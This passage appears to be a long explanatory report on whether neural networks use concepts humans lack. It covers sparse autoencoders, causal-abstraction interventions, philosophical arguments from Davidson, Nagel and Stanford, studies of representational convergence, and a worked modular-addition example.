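# Human concepts as a limit on hypotheses about non-human cognition

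## What it means for a network to use a concept humans lack

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Automatic training sets its constants, so no programmer wrote its method for solving a problem. Anyone who has the network's file can inspect the arithmetic. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system, but that these facts give them no understanding of it. Researchers therefore look for a simpler account, in which some of the numbers inside the network stand for things people have names for, such as the language of a text or a running total. The researchers supply these names. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have both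 considered whether a network might also use concepts that people do not have, and whether people could state and test a hypothesis about one.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a multiple-choice example. A language model reads that coconuts are brown, then a question about their colour, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, and the model answers C. Suppose a researcher overwrites some component of the model's internal numbers with the same component from another question, whose correct option comes fourth in a list labelled K, B, Q and D. The model's answer changes from C to A. This fits the hypothesis that the component stands for the correct answer's position in the list, because A is the fourth label in the coconut question. If the component stood for the correct answer's letter, overwriting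 it should have pushed the model towards D.

The researcher could reach that conclusion only because they already had the concept "fourth in the list". If the component had tracked a distinction that nobody had ever drawn, the researcher would have seen the same kind of evidence, one letter changing to another. They would then have proposed nothing or, more likely and worse, the nearest familiar concept.

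### Activations and dictionary features

A network's activations at a layer are the numbers it holds there while it processes an input. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of those numbers. How far the activations extend along a direction is a single number that varies between inputs. Much interpretability research assumes that networks store concepts as directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the individual numbers, or neurons, in language models tend to encode many concepts at once, rather than each having its own meaning.

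The sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for finding better units. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a list z of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, with most of them at zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. One common version of the training minimises

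‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the right-hand term is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ. Raising λ drives more strengths to zero. Another version drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest strengths. Peng and colleagues give the motive for sparsity: a whole collection of texts may touch on a great many concepts, while any one sentence contains very few.

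For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 rebuild the activation exactly. So do strengths of 0, 0 and 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the two-entry solution and 0.5 for the one-entry solution, so training favours the one-entry solution. An encoder that keeps only the largest strength finds the one-entry solution directly, because the activation extends 3, 4 and 5 along the three directions.

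Each entry is a dictionary feature, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies by input. No step of this procedure requires a human concept, which makes it attractive to anyone looking for unfamiliar ones, but it still relies on human assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using a sparse autoencoder means accepting a theory in which features are sparse and lie along straight lines. In the toy case, the activation (3, 4) was consistent with the network using either one concept at strength 5 or two concepts at strengths 3 and 4, and the choice between them came from the penalty.

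Labeling a feature means writing a short description of what it responds to, and this step relies fully on human concepts, whether a person or another language model writes the description. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are at their best in discovering "unknown concepts", by which they mean concepts that the researcher could not have specified beforehand as the answer to the question. Their example is surprise, a familiar concept that might turn out to predict how many people click on a headline. They also define a concept by its description in natural language, and by that definition a feature that nobody can describe does not count as interpretable, whatever its role in the network.

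### Testing a hypothesis by intervention

A network may not use a feature even if a label fits that feature well. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an internal variable and observing what happens downstream. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with a small network. The network receives the inputs 0 and 1, for false and true. It computes two intermediate values, −0.34 and 0.94, then an output of −1.2, which counts as false. If the experimenter sets the first intermediate value to 1.34 and leaves everything else alone, the output becomes 0.48, which counts as true.

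Causal abstraction uses such interventions to test the hypothesis that a simpler, high-level algorithm describes what the network does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The researcher proposes an algorithm, such as one that computes x + y, stores the result, and then adds z. The researcher then guesses which part of the network holds the stored result, a guess called the alignment. Finally, the researcher intervenes on the algorithm and the network in the same way and compares the outcomes.

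Suppose the network is adding 1, 2 and 3. The researcher also runs it on 4, 7 and 9, copies the activations thought to represent x + y from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. The matching change in the algorithm replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 7, so it outputs 11 + 3 = 14. If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence for the hypothesis. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of many such pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, with a perfect score of 1.

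Real networks seldom store a result in one neuron, so researchers usually swap only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions. If the direction is again (0.6, 0.8) and the two runs have activations (3, 4) and (10, 5), the first extends 5 units along that direction and the second extends 10. Replacing the first run's 5 units with the second's 10 turns (3, 4) into (6, 8). The swap would not change any part of the activation at right angles to the direction.

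This test distinguishes rival candidates because each would produce a different output. With the same two sums, a location that held x + z would produce 15, one that held y + z would produce 17, and one that already held the full total would produce 20. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, after training on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. The experimenters listed five possible states for a layer: nothing summed yet, any one of the three pairs summed, or everything summed. They then measured how well these candidates fitted the successive layers.

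People who know how people add proposed all five candidates. If a layer held some other intermediate quantity, all five might score low. That would be informative, but it would not identify a sixth candidate, because causal abstraction tests candidates and does not supply them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that "no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test". They also trained a very small network to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true", tried only two candidate algorithms on it, and found perfect implementations of both. A familiar hypothesis can therefore pass every intervention even when an incompatible one also passes, at least in networks of that size.

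With Muratore and Mathis's method, the researcher no longer has to write an algorithm. For the coconut question, the researcher declares the four possible answers and a rule that the transplant should carry over the other question's position. An optimiser then finds the directions that make the rule hold. But someone still has to know which answers the variable concerns and how changing it should affect them. It is hard to see how anyone would specify this for a variable they had no idea of.

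### Two circles

The field's standard picture of the problem comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who presented it in a 2022 keynote (summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2*, 2022) and again in a 2023 talk. One circle, H, contains the concepts humans have, and another, M, contains the concepts a given machine uses. The circles partly overlap, leaving some concepts that only humans have (H − M) and some that only the machine has (M − H).

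Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, introduces the circles using two people rather than a person and a machine. She is Korean and wants to explain *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and has to grow over time. To explain it properly, she says, she would have to expand her listener's circle by teaching them a good deal about Korean culture. She expects the gap between humans and machines to be larger, since they do not share even basics such as having families or wanting to survive.

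Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, leaves out irrelevant information, and can be passed from one agent to another. For example, a person who has learned what a beak is can use that concept to pick out birds. Slightly more generally, a concept is a reusable distinction that a person or a network draws among cases and uses in solving a task. A machine-only concept is one that is in M and not now in H, whether or not people could learn it. Because H grows, a concept can stop being machine-only. A chess grandmaster has chess concepts that most people lack, so it is sensible to count a concept as part of H if some people have it.

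Kim's favourite example of something in M − H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which baffled the commentators. The move is a good illustration but rather weak evidence, because it is an output, and any concept behind it has to be inferred. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, claim only that AlphaGo may have had a general concept that motivated the move. Schut and colleagues list other sources of superhuman play, including raw computing power and new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge. They count the latter as superhuman knowledge too, so their M − H includes new connections between old concepts, and such a connection could produce a surprising move without any new distinction.

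Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts humans and networks seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. Researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text and named it the "sentiment neuron". Whether this is a shared concept depends on how closely the network's distinction must match the human one, and nobody has set that standard.

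*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines H more narrowly, as the part of M that human interpreters can adequately relate to their own concepts. This excludes human concepts that the model lacks. The definition suits a study of one model's contents, but it is less convenient for asking what people could learn, because learning adds to the concepts humans have. This report therefore uses H in Kim's wider sense from here on.

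### Grades of unfamiliarity

"A concept humans lack" can describe very different situations, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from sliding between them.

In the mildest case, a network uses a concept that has no single word but is easy to describe in a phrase. Peng and colleagues list a dictionary feature, from a sparse autoencoder trained on congressional speeches, that responds to criticism of Congress for inaction or lack of progress. Another, from a general body of text, responds to things that end in "it". English has no word for either, but any reader understands both immediately. Both are combinations of concepts already in H, so they don't limit what researchers can hypothesise.

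It is harder to specify a concept that people can learn from examples but cannot readily put into a phrase. Schut and colleagues sought concepts of this kind in their chess study, in which grandmasters studied moves by the program AlphaZero. People learn many ordinary distinctions the same way, such as the difference between two similar accents, and can then apply them to new cases without being able to explain how they tell.

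Some structures are easiest to state exactly as mathematics or as a procedure. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Engels and others, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on a circle, and that the models use this geometry in calculations about dates. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, then four days after Friday is 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the answer is Tuesday. On the circle, adding days corresponds to rotating by an angle. This is an easy case because the content is familiar. Only the format needs mathematics, and a drawing of the week as a clock face conveys most of it. One can imagine a harder case in which people had only a formula for a variable. A mathematician could compute its value for any input and still have no feel for what the inputs with high values had in common.

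The last category is concepts that people could not grasp at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and describe them both as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms and as fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. The first description is the weaker claim. An untranslatable concept, in this sense, is a machine-only concept that no available teaching or explanation would bring into H, and it could stop being untranslatable when somebody finds a better explanation. The stronger claim is that human minds could never grasp the concept. No one can produce an agreed example of an alien concept, because nobody could explain what it was an example of. Pierucci and colleagues draw an analogy with Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, in which Nagel argues that objective knowledge of another creature may leave parts of its experience beyond our imagining. But Nagel's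 subject is experience, and people might be able to learn how a bat sorts insects from leaves even if they cannot learn what it is like to do the sorting.

When a researcher cannot say what a feature stands for, any of these situations is possible. The feature may also stand for nothing. Pierucci and colleagues stress that most ways of dividing up a network's internal states are arbitrary, and they reserve the term "representation" for structures that track some regularity and play a reproducible part in the computation.

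### Having a word, having a concept, and referring

Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can say "blue" for both. English speakers can still tell a pale sky from a navy jacket, so they have the distinction without the pair of words. People can also learn a word without learning to apply it. Someone who has read a two-line gloss of the Korean word *jeong* can ask a Korean friend about it, but would probably do badly at sorting real friendships into those that have it and those that do not.

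Referring to something takes even less. "Entry 3 of the dictionary" identifies an internal variable exactly, and so do instructions for locating it. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation and distinguish it from interpretation, which would say in human terms what the variable encodes. Designation is enough for a good deal of science. A researcher can measure entry 3 on a million inputs, double it, delete it, and record what changes, without knowing what it means. But designation does not enable the researcher to look at a new input and judge, without running the network, whether entry 3 will be active, though someone who had the concept could. Hewitt and colleagues, who want researchers to coin new words for machine concepts, accept that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They see the new word as a way to refer to the concept and to remind readers that the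 machine's distinction is probably not ours, for example by writing "sentiment" with a subscript M.

A person who can designate a variable and experiment on it may still settle on the wrong account of it because the right one never came to mind. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by listing the explanations they can think of, ruling out all but one, and believing the one that remains. This is reliable only if the true explanation was on the list. Stanford argues from the historical record that for fundamental theories it often was not. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported equally well and that later scientists adopted. These alternatives were ordinary theories that had not occurred to anybody, rather than exotic ones that no evidence could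 ever distinguish from the accepted theory. One of his main cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, which supposed that the parts of a parent's body give off particles that build the same parts in the child. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never conceived of the idea that parent and child are alike because both grow from the same inherited material.

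## Arguments about whether untranslatable concepts exist

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about alien concepts, which people would never think of, unlike the account of heredity that Darwin missed and later biologists found. If a model has many alien concepts and they matter to what it does, the attempt to explain it to people may be fundamentally flawed. They therefore think interpretability depends on the conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to behaviour and beyond human understanding.

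This conjecture could be true even if a network contained thousands of concepts that nobody could ever understand, provided those concepts contributed little to what the network does. It could also be true if the network depended on concepts that take years to teach.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the conjecture as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". They do not define the class, and they say they offer no arguments that either form is true. They model the principle on the universality of computers. One general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and they hope for a theory in which some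 intelligences can similarly explain any other of the same class. They compare the idea to a view held by the physicist David Deutsch.

The analogy overlooks the difference between simulating a system and understanding it. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can run any neural network by hand and learn its output without understanding anything about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves tie understanding to compression. For them, an explanation should be much shorter than the observations it accounts for, and short in a way that helps people, unlike a compressed computer file. Being able to simulate a system does not guarantee such an explanation.

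The weak form has its own problem, because the proposed measure of "most" can miss rare but important concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using something like the share of variance explained, which favours whatever happens often. Suppose a medical model uses some strange concept for only one patient in a million, but that concept determines whether the model recommends surgery for that patient. An account that omitted the concept would still score almost perfectly.

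### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that there are more possible distinctions inside a network than people could ever describe. They start with the set of all states the network could be in at one point in its computation, where each state is a list of activations. They define a property as any subset of these states. For example, "the refusal feature is active" picks out some of the states. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be English, mathematics or computer code. One can list all finite strings, ordered by length and then alphabetically, so the set of possible descriptions is what mathematicians call countable.

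If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states, and a theorem of Georg Cantor's shows that no list can contain every subset of them. The proof is short. Take an endless sequence of different states and the list of descriptions that pick out properties. Now build a new property as follows. Include the first state if the first description leaves it out, and leave it out if the first description includes it. Treat the second state and the second description the same way, and so on. The new property disagrees with every description on the list about at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. (The recipe just given is itself finite, but it belongs to a richer language, in which one can discuss what the original descriptions mean. The same construction then works against the richer language.)

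The proof is sound, but it relies on very little that is specific to networks. The temperature of a cup of tea also varies continuously, so the tea has more properties in this sense than anyone could describe, but that is no reason to think it has concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this point and leave the question of which subsets a trained model uses to experiments.

One can take their argument further. Their descriptions may include computer code, and a network's file is a finite piece of code. "The states from which this file goes on to produce the answer *yes*" is therefore a finite description, though a long and unhelpful one. Every property that a digital network computes can be described this way, so no such network could be using a property that has no finite description.

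For real networks, as the paper also says, the issue is how long the descriptions are, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and the set of states is therefore finite. Ten units that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. A property includes or excludes each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ strings shorter than 1,014 bits, so such strings can describe fewer than one property in a thousand. Nearly all the properties therefore take about 1,024 bits to state, hardly fewer than it takes to mark each state as included or excluded. That is only about 128 typed characters, but a hundred units have about 10³⁰ states, and stating a typical property would take more storage than exists in the world.

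But a network could not use a typical property either. Its file describes whatever it computes, so a network with a million 16-bit constants cannot compute a property whose shortest description is much longer than 16 million bits. This rules out almost every property of its hundred units. Some of the remaining properties still have descriptions far too long for a person to take in. Sixteen million bits is about as much text as three or four novels, and modern language models are vastly larger.

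The counting argument therefore leaves open a real possibility of untranslatable concepts, though a much smaller one than its use of infinities implies. Even a concept that needs a long description isn't untranslatable for that reason, because the length depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Defining "dog" in terms of the brightness of dots in a photograph would take an enormous book, yet small children learn the concept from a few dogs. People may likewise be able to learn a distinction that takes a million words to state, even if it is far from the concepts they have now.

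Pierucci and colleagues also appeal to universal approximation theorems, which show that, under suitable mathematical conditions, neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. None of these conditions requires that people be able to understand the function. The theorems therefore remove one possible reason for thinking that networks must use human concepts, but they don't show what networks learn to compute through training.

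The paper's imagined cases are easier to think about. One is the point halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That point exists, since any two lists of numbers have an average, but the paper agrees that it matters only if the model does something stable with it. A better case is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. A person would probably call this "overturned expectation", but the network might be tracking something more specific. Still, readers can follow the list, so this looks like a concept they might learn from more examples.

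### What the search methods can find

Researchers keep finding sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and other things they already had words for, which is puzzling if networks can represent so much. Pierucci and colleagues call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist's question about why nobody has seen any aliens, and answer that researchers have mostly looked for familiar things. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, needs examples labelled by people. Network Dissection compares units in image networks with a fixed list of visual concepts. To find persona vectors, directions associated with character traits, researchers start with a description of the trait in ordinary language. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers commonly judge its results by whether they can label them afterwards.

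If a network has 100 concepts, 60 of them familiar to people, a researcher who searches for 40 familiar concepts might find 38. The researcher could get the same result from a network that had only the 60 familiar concepts. The search shows that the network shares at least 38 concepts with people, but not whether it also has unfamiliar ones. The selection argument therefore shows that the absence of strange concepts from the literature is weak evidence that networks lack them, but it provides no evidence that networks have them.

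The argument's force also varies with the method. It applies fully to probes, because a probe for sentiment can only return sentiment. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder label its features only after training, so any features they fail to label remain in the dictionary and can still be counted and studied. These features may be junk, though, and the method's assumption of sparsity partly shapes them.

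A different experiment would avoid the selection effect. Suppose a researcher could replace every internal variable of a network with a value computed from its human label alone, and the network then performed as well as before on everything it could do. It would then be unlikely that the network relied on important concepts outside the labels. A biased search could not produce that result, because any missing concept would reduce performance.

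### Davidson on failures of translation

Some philosophers would object that the idea of an untranslatable concept makes no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacked the view that people from different cultures or periods see the world through systems of concepts that cannot be translated into one another. He identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can all be translated into one another. Two groups would then have different schemes if translation between their languages failed, and he considered total and partial failure in turn.

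Translation could fail totally only if there were some reason to count an activity as language even though nobody could translate any of it. One suggested reason is that the activity organises the world. Davidson replied that a person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be bewildered if asked to organise the closet itself without moving its contents. Similarly, a language that organises the world must already pick out objects in it, much as our languages do.

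On another account, a conceptual scheme is a language that fits the evidence. Davidson argued that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so a foreign scheme would have to be largely true yet untranslatable. But he concluded that we cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German.

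One could similarly argue that any evidence that a network's feature has no human meaning is equally evidence that the feature is not a concept. This follows from Peng and colleagues' definition, on which a natural-language description defines a concept. Davidson considered a quick argument of this form about speech and found it unsatisfactory because it stipulates that speech must be translatable.

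The argument looks even weaker for networks, because researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by intervening on it, which requires no translation. Davidson's approach to truth also does not carry over easily, because he was discussing speakers, who have beliefs and hold sentences to be true, while a single variable inside a network does neither.

His account of partial translation failure is more useful here. He accepted that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate in another language matches. He argued that people can recognise such a gap because they can translate most of the rest, and because the two languages share a common set of objects for their predicates to apply to.

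This describes an interpretability researcher's situation rather well. The researcher and the network are given the same sentences or chess positions. The researcher can list the positions on which a feature is active and see that no chess term picks out the same ones. Davidson's argument therefore seems to allow for machine-only concepts, and perhaps for a few that stay untranslatable, but it counts against the idea of a network whose concepts are all beyond us.

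Davidson also saw a problem in separating differences in concepts from differences in belief. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend admires the handsome yawl. The friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or may use the word "yawl" differently. Davidson held that no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to beliefs rather than concepts. The same problem arises with a network feature that is active on both dogs and wolves. One researcher could say that the network has the concept of a dog and mistakes wolves for dogs, and another that it has a broader concept for which English has no common word. If Davidson is right, the boundary of M − H depends partly on how charitably people choose to interpret the network.

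If we ask a language model, even a more capable one, to explain another model's unfamiliar concept, we have to check the explanation in some other way, for instance by testing whether it predicts when the feature will be active. Davidson discussed a similar case, in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian cannot be translated into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

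Others would deny that there is anything to translate. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a neural network's credit score. She points at a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses her. Cappelen and Dever think that philosophical theories of meaning can give a better answer. The bank may well be right about that neuron, but as a general claim about networks, its reply is hard to reconcile with experiments like the one about coconuts, in which transplanting one component of a model's activations carried over an answer's position in the list.

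### Human text and natural abstractions

Another reason to doubt that language models have many untranslatable concepts is that they learn from people. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a model trained mostly on human writing, and then adjusted to human instructions and preferences, should share a great many human categories, but they deny that it must share all of them. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, so the model can learn any intermediate quantity that improves its predictions, whether or not a writer had it in mind.

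Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, criticise the assumption that networks learn human concepts just by getting good at a task. They suggest that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and that networks have not been trained under any such requirement. People also face many different tasks, whereas a network that only has to sort pictures can often get by with shortcuts. These points seem strongest for image classifiers. Language models have to produce words that people understand across a wide range of tasks, so something like the pressure to communicate acts on their outputs, though much less directly on the internal steps that produce them. A program that learned a board game only by playing against itself would be under no such pressure.

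Another argument starts from the world rather than the training text. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the structure of the world leads minds to certain concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, yet a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure, cover nearly everything about it that matters at a distance. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most things have such compact summaries, that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones, and that human concepts are mostly among them. If he is right, M − H should contain few important concepts.

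The last step doesn't follow from the others. Entropy was as good a summary of a gas in the Middle Ages as it is now, but nobody had the concept until the nineteenth century. A capable network might likewise find natural summaries that people haven't yet found. The hypothesis does give some reason to expect that people could learn such concepts, because a compact summary of something in the world they share with the network is probably teachable.

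### Convergence between networks

Experiments on whether separately trained networks come to resemble one another might seem to test this idea. In the best-known claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and others (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

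To test for convergence, researchers take a set of pictures with captions, run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and compare the resulting activations. One measure is neighbour overlap. For each picture, they find the k other pictures with the closest activations in the vision model. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the neighbouring captions belong to the neighbouring pictures. Global measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the items.

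In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that bigger networks can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. On a typical global measure, the score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows with the ratio of network width to the number of items. For neighbour overlap, the chance score with k neighbours and n items is k/(n − 1), whatever the width, which is about 1 per cent for ten neighbours and 1,000 items.

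Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances of a lucky match.

Their correction is to repeatedly shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, recompute the final score each time, and use the results to set a threshold for what chance can produce. They then set scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest. If the threshold is 0.30 and the maximum is 1, a raw score of 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.20.

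After this correction, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace the loss of global convergence partly to how the correction treats the best match over layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead and prepared the data as the 2024 study had, the correction did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence is an open question.

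Koepke and others found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of items and inferred that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test becoming finer, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set.

Even if the strongest version were true, people might still be unable to understand what the networks had converged on. Pierucci and colleagues make this point, and the measures of convergence support it. Neighbour overlap shows that two models place the same pictures close together, but not what the pictures have in common. No person takes part in the comparison, so two networks could agree perfectly about a distinction that nobody can describe.

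The argument from convergence to readability also assumes that people are converging on the same thing. This is somewhat plausible, since people also learn from the world. But the hypothesis is about what happens as models become more capable, and human brains are not getting bigger. Networks might come closer to human concepts for a while and then go past them together.

The evidence also leaves a lot of room for untranslatable concepts. If two models share three of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, they agree far more than chance would predict, but they still disagree about the other seven. The pictures in these tests also come with captions, and where people wrote them, some of the agreement may reflect how people describe pictures.

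### Nagel and the limits of human concepts

Davidson thought we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. Nagel was much less troubled by the idea of facts that people cannot conceive. The main example in *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) is what a bat's experience is like, but a short passage concerns human concepts in general.

Nagel points out that there can be facts no one has conceived of. Infinite numbers of different sizes, for example, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them. He suggests that there may also be facts that people could never represent, even if the species lasted for ever, because the structure of our minds does not allow for the concepts. He adds that we can have good reason to believe in such facts without being able to state them. In his example, Martians might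 be unable to form any idea of what human experience is like, but they would be wrong to conclude that it was like nothing in particular.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that nothing can exist unless we can describe it, but it helps much less in deciding whether networks have untranslatable concepts. Nagel thinks we can't grasp the bat's experience because that requires a point of view like the bat's. He sees no comparable obstacle to learning about a bat's nervous system, which scientists can study from outside. They can study a network's variables from outside too. If people can't understand some of those variables, it must be for another reason, such as having to keep track of thousands of quantities at once to use the concept.

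Another of Nagel's examples fits networks better. A Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon, but would never understand the human concept of lightning or its place in our visual experience. A person might likewise use mathematics or instruments to find out exactly what a network's feature tracks, yet never learn to sort the cases as the network does. Whether the concept has then been translated is partly a matter of definition, and for many practical purposes it wouldn't matter.

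### The historical record

Stanford's historical case for unconceived alternatives supports the more modest of Nagel's possibilities. Like the scientists Stanford studied, researchers who explain neural networks often reason by elimination, testing a few candidate algorithms and keeping the one that passes. Physicists and biologists missed serious alternatives for generations, so this younger field is probably missing some too.

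The comparison isn't exact, because Stanford's argument concerns fundamental theories about matters such as heredity, where there is no clear limit on the possible explanations. Some questions about networks are much narrower. When a small network adds three numbers, there are only a few partial sums it could be holding. Interpretability researchers can also repeat any experiment exactly and change any variable they like, which Darwin could not do when he studied heredity. This helps them eliminate wrong hypotheses faster, but it doesn't help them think of the right one. The historical argument is therefore most worrying for large models doing open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

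One reply is that people did eventually think of the missing alternatives, since all of Stanford's examples are theories that later scientists conceived and taught to their students. Taken at face value, the historical record suggests that unconceived concepts are common and that people eventually reach them. This supports the existence of machine-only concepts but counts against untranslatable ones.

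But the second half of that inference has the same selection problem as the search for familiar features. Historians can list an alternative only after somebody has conceived it, so theories that no human could ever conceive would leave no trace in the history of science. The record would look the same whether or not such theories existed, so it provides almost no evidence about whether untranslatable concepts exist.

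If a network uses a concept that people will work out in forty years, the concept is not untranslatable in any deep sense. But someone who has to decide this year whether to trust the network is in much the same position as if it were.

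## Small networks and the testing of variables without names

Researchers can state a hypothesis in mathematics, or pick out an internal variable and experiment on it, before anyone has words for what the variable stands for. They have had most success with this approach in very small networks, on tasks that mathematicians already understand.

### A network that adds by turning dials

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks and weekdays, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 7, 3 + 5 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to add with a modulus of 113. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. It trained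 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

The network's internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as an input ran from 0 to 112, which was an early clue to the network's method. A Fourier transform splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies, and researchers can apply it to a table of numbers without knowing what the numbers are for. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the table that turns each input symbol into activations used only six to any noticeable degree, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

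A wave of frequency k gives the number a two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the network in effect places each number on a dial. Turning the dial by one number's angle and then by another's adds the two numbers. The network has only the sines and cosines of the angles, but an identity from school trigonometry is enough to combine them:

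cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

A similar identity gives sin(w(a + b)). The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

With a modulus of 7 and w = 2π/7, neighbouring numbers are about 51 degrees apart. For a = 3 and b = 5, the two cosines are −0.901 and −0.223 and the two sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The left side of the identity is therefore 0.201 + 0.423, or about 0.62, which is also the cosine for the number 1. The answer c = 1 scores cos(7w) = 1, while 0 and 2 both score 0.62 and the rest score below zero.

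With a modulus of 113, the positions are much closer together. On a dial where each number is one small step from the last, an answer that was off by 1 would score 0.998, and a little noise could push it above the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five dials that turn at different speeds, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer one above it would score about −2.

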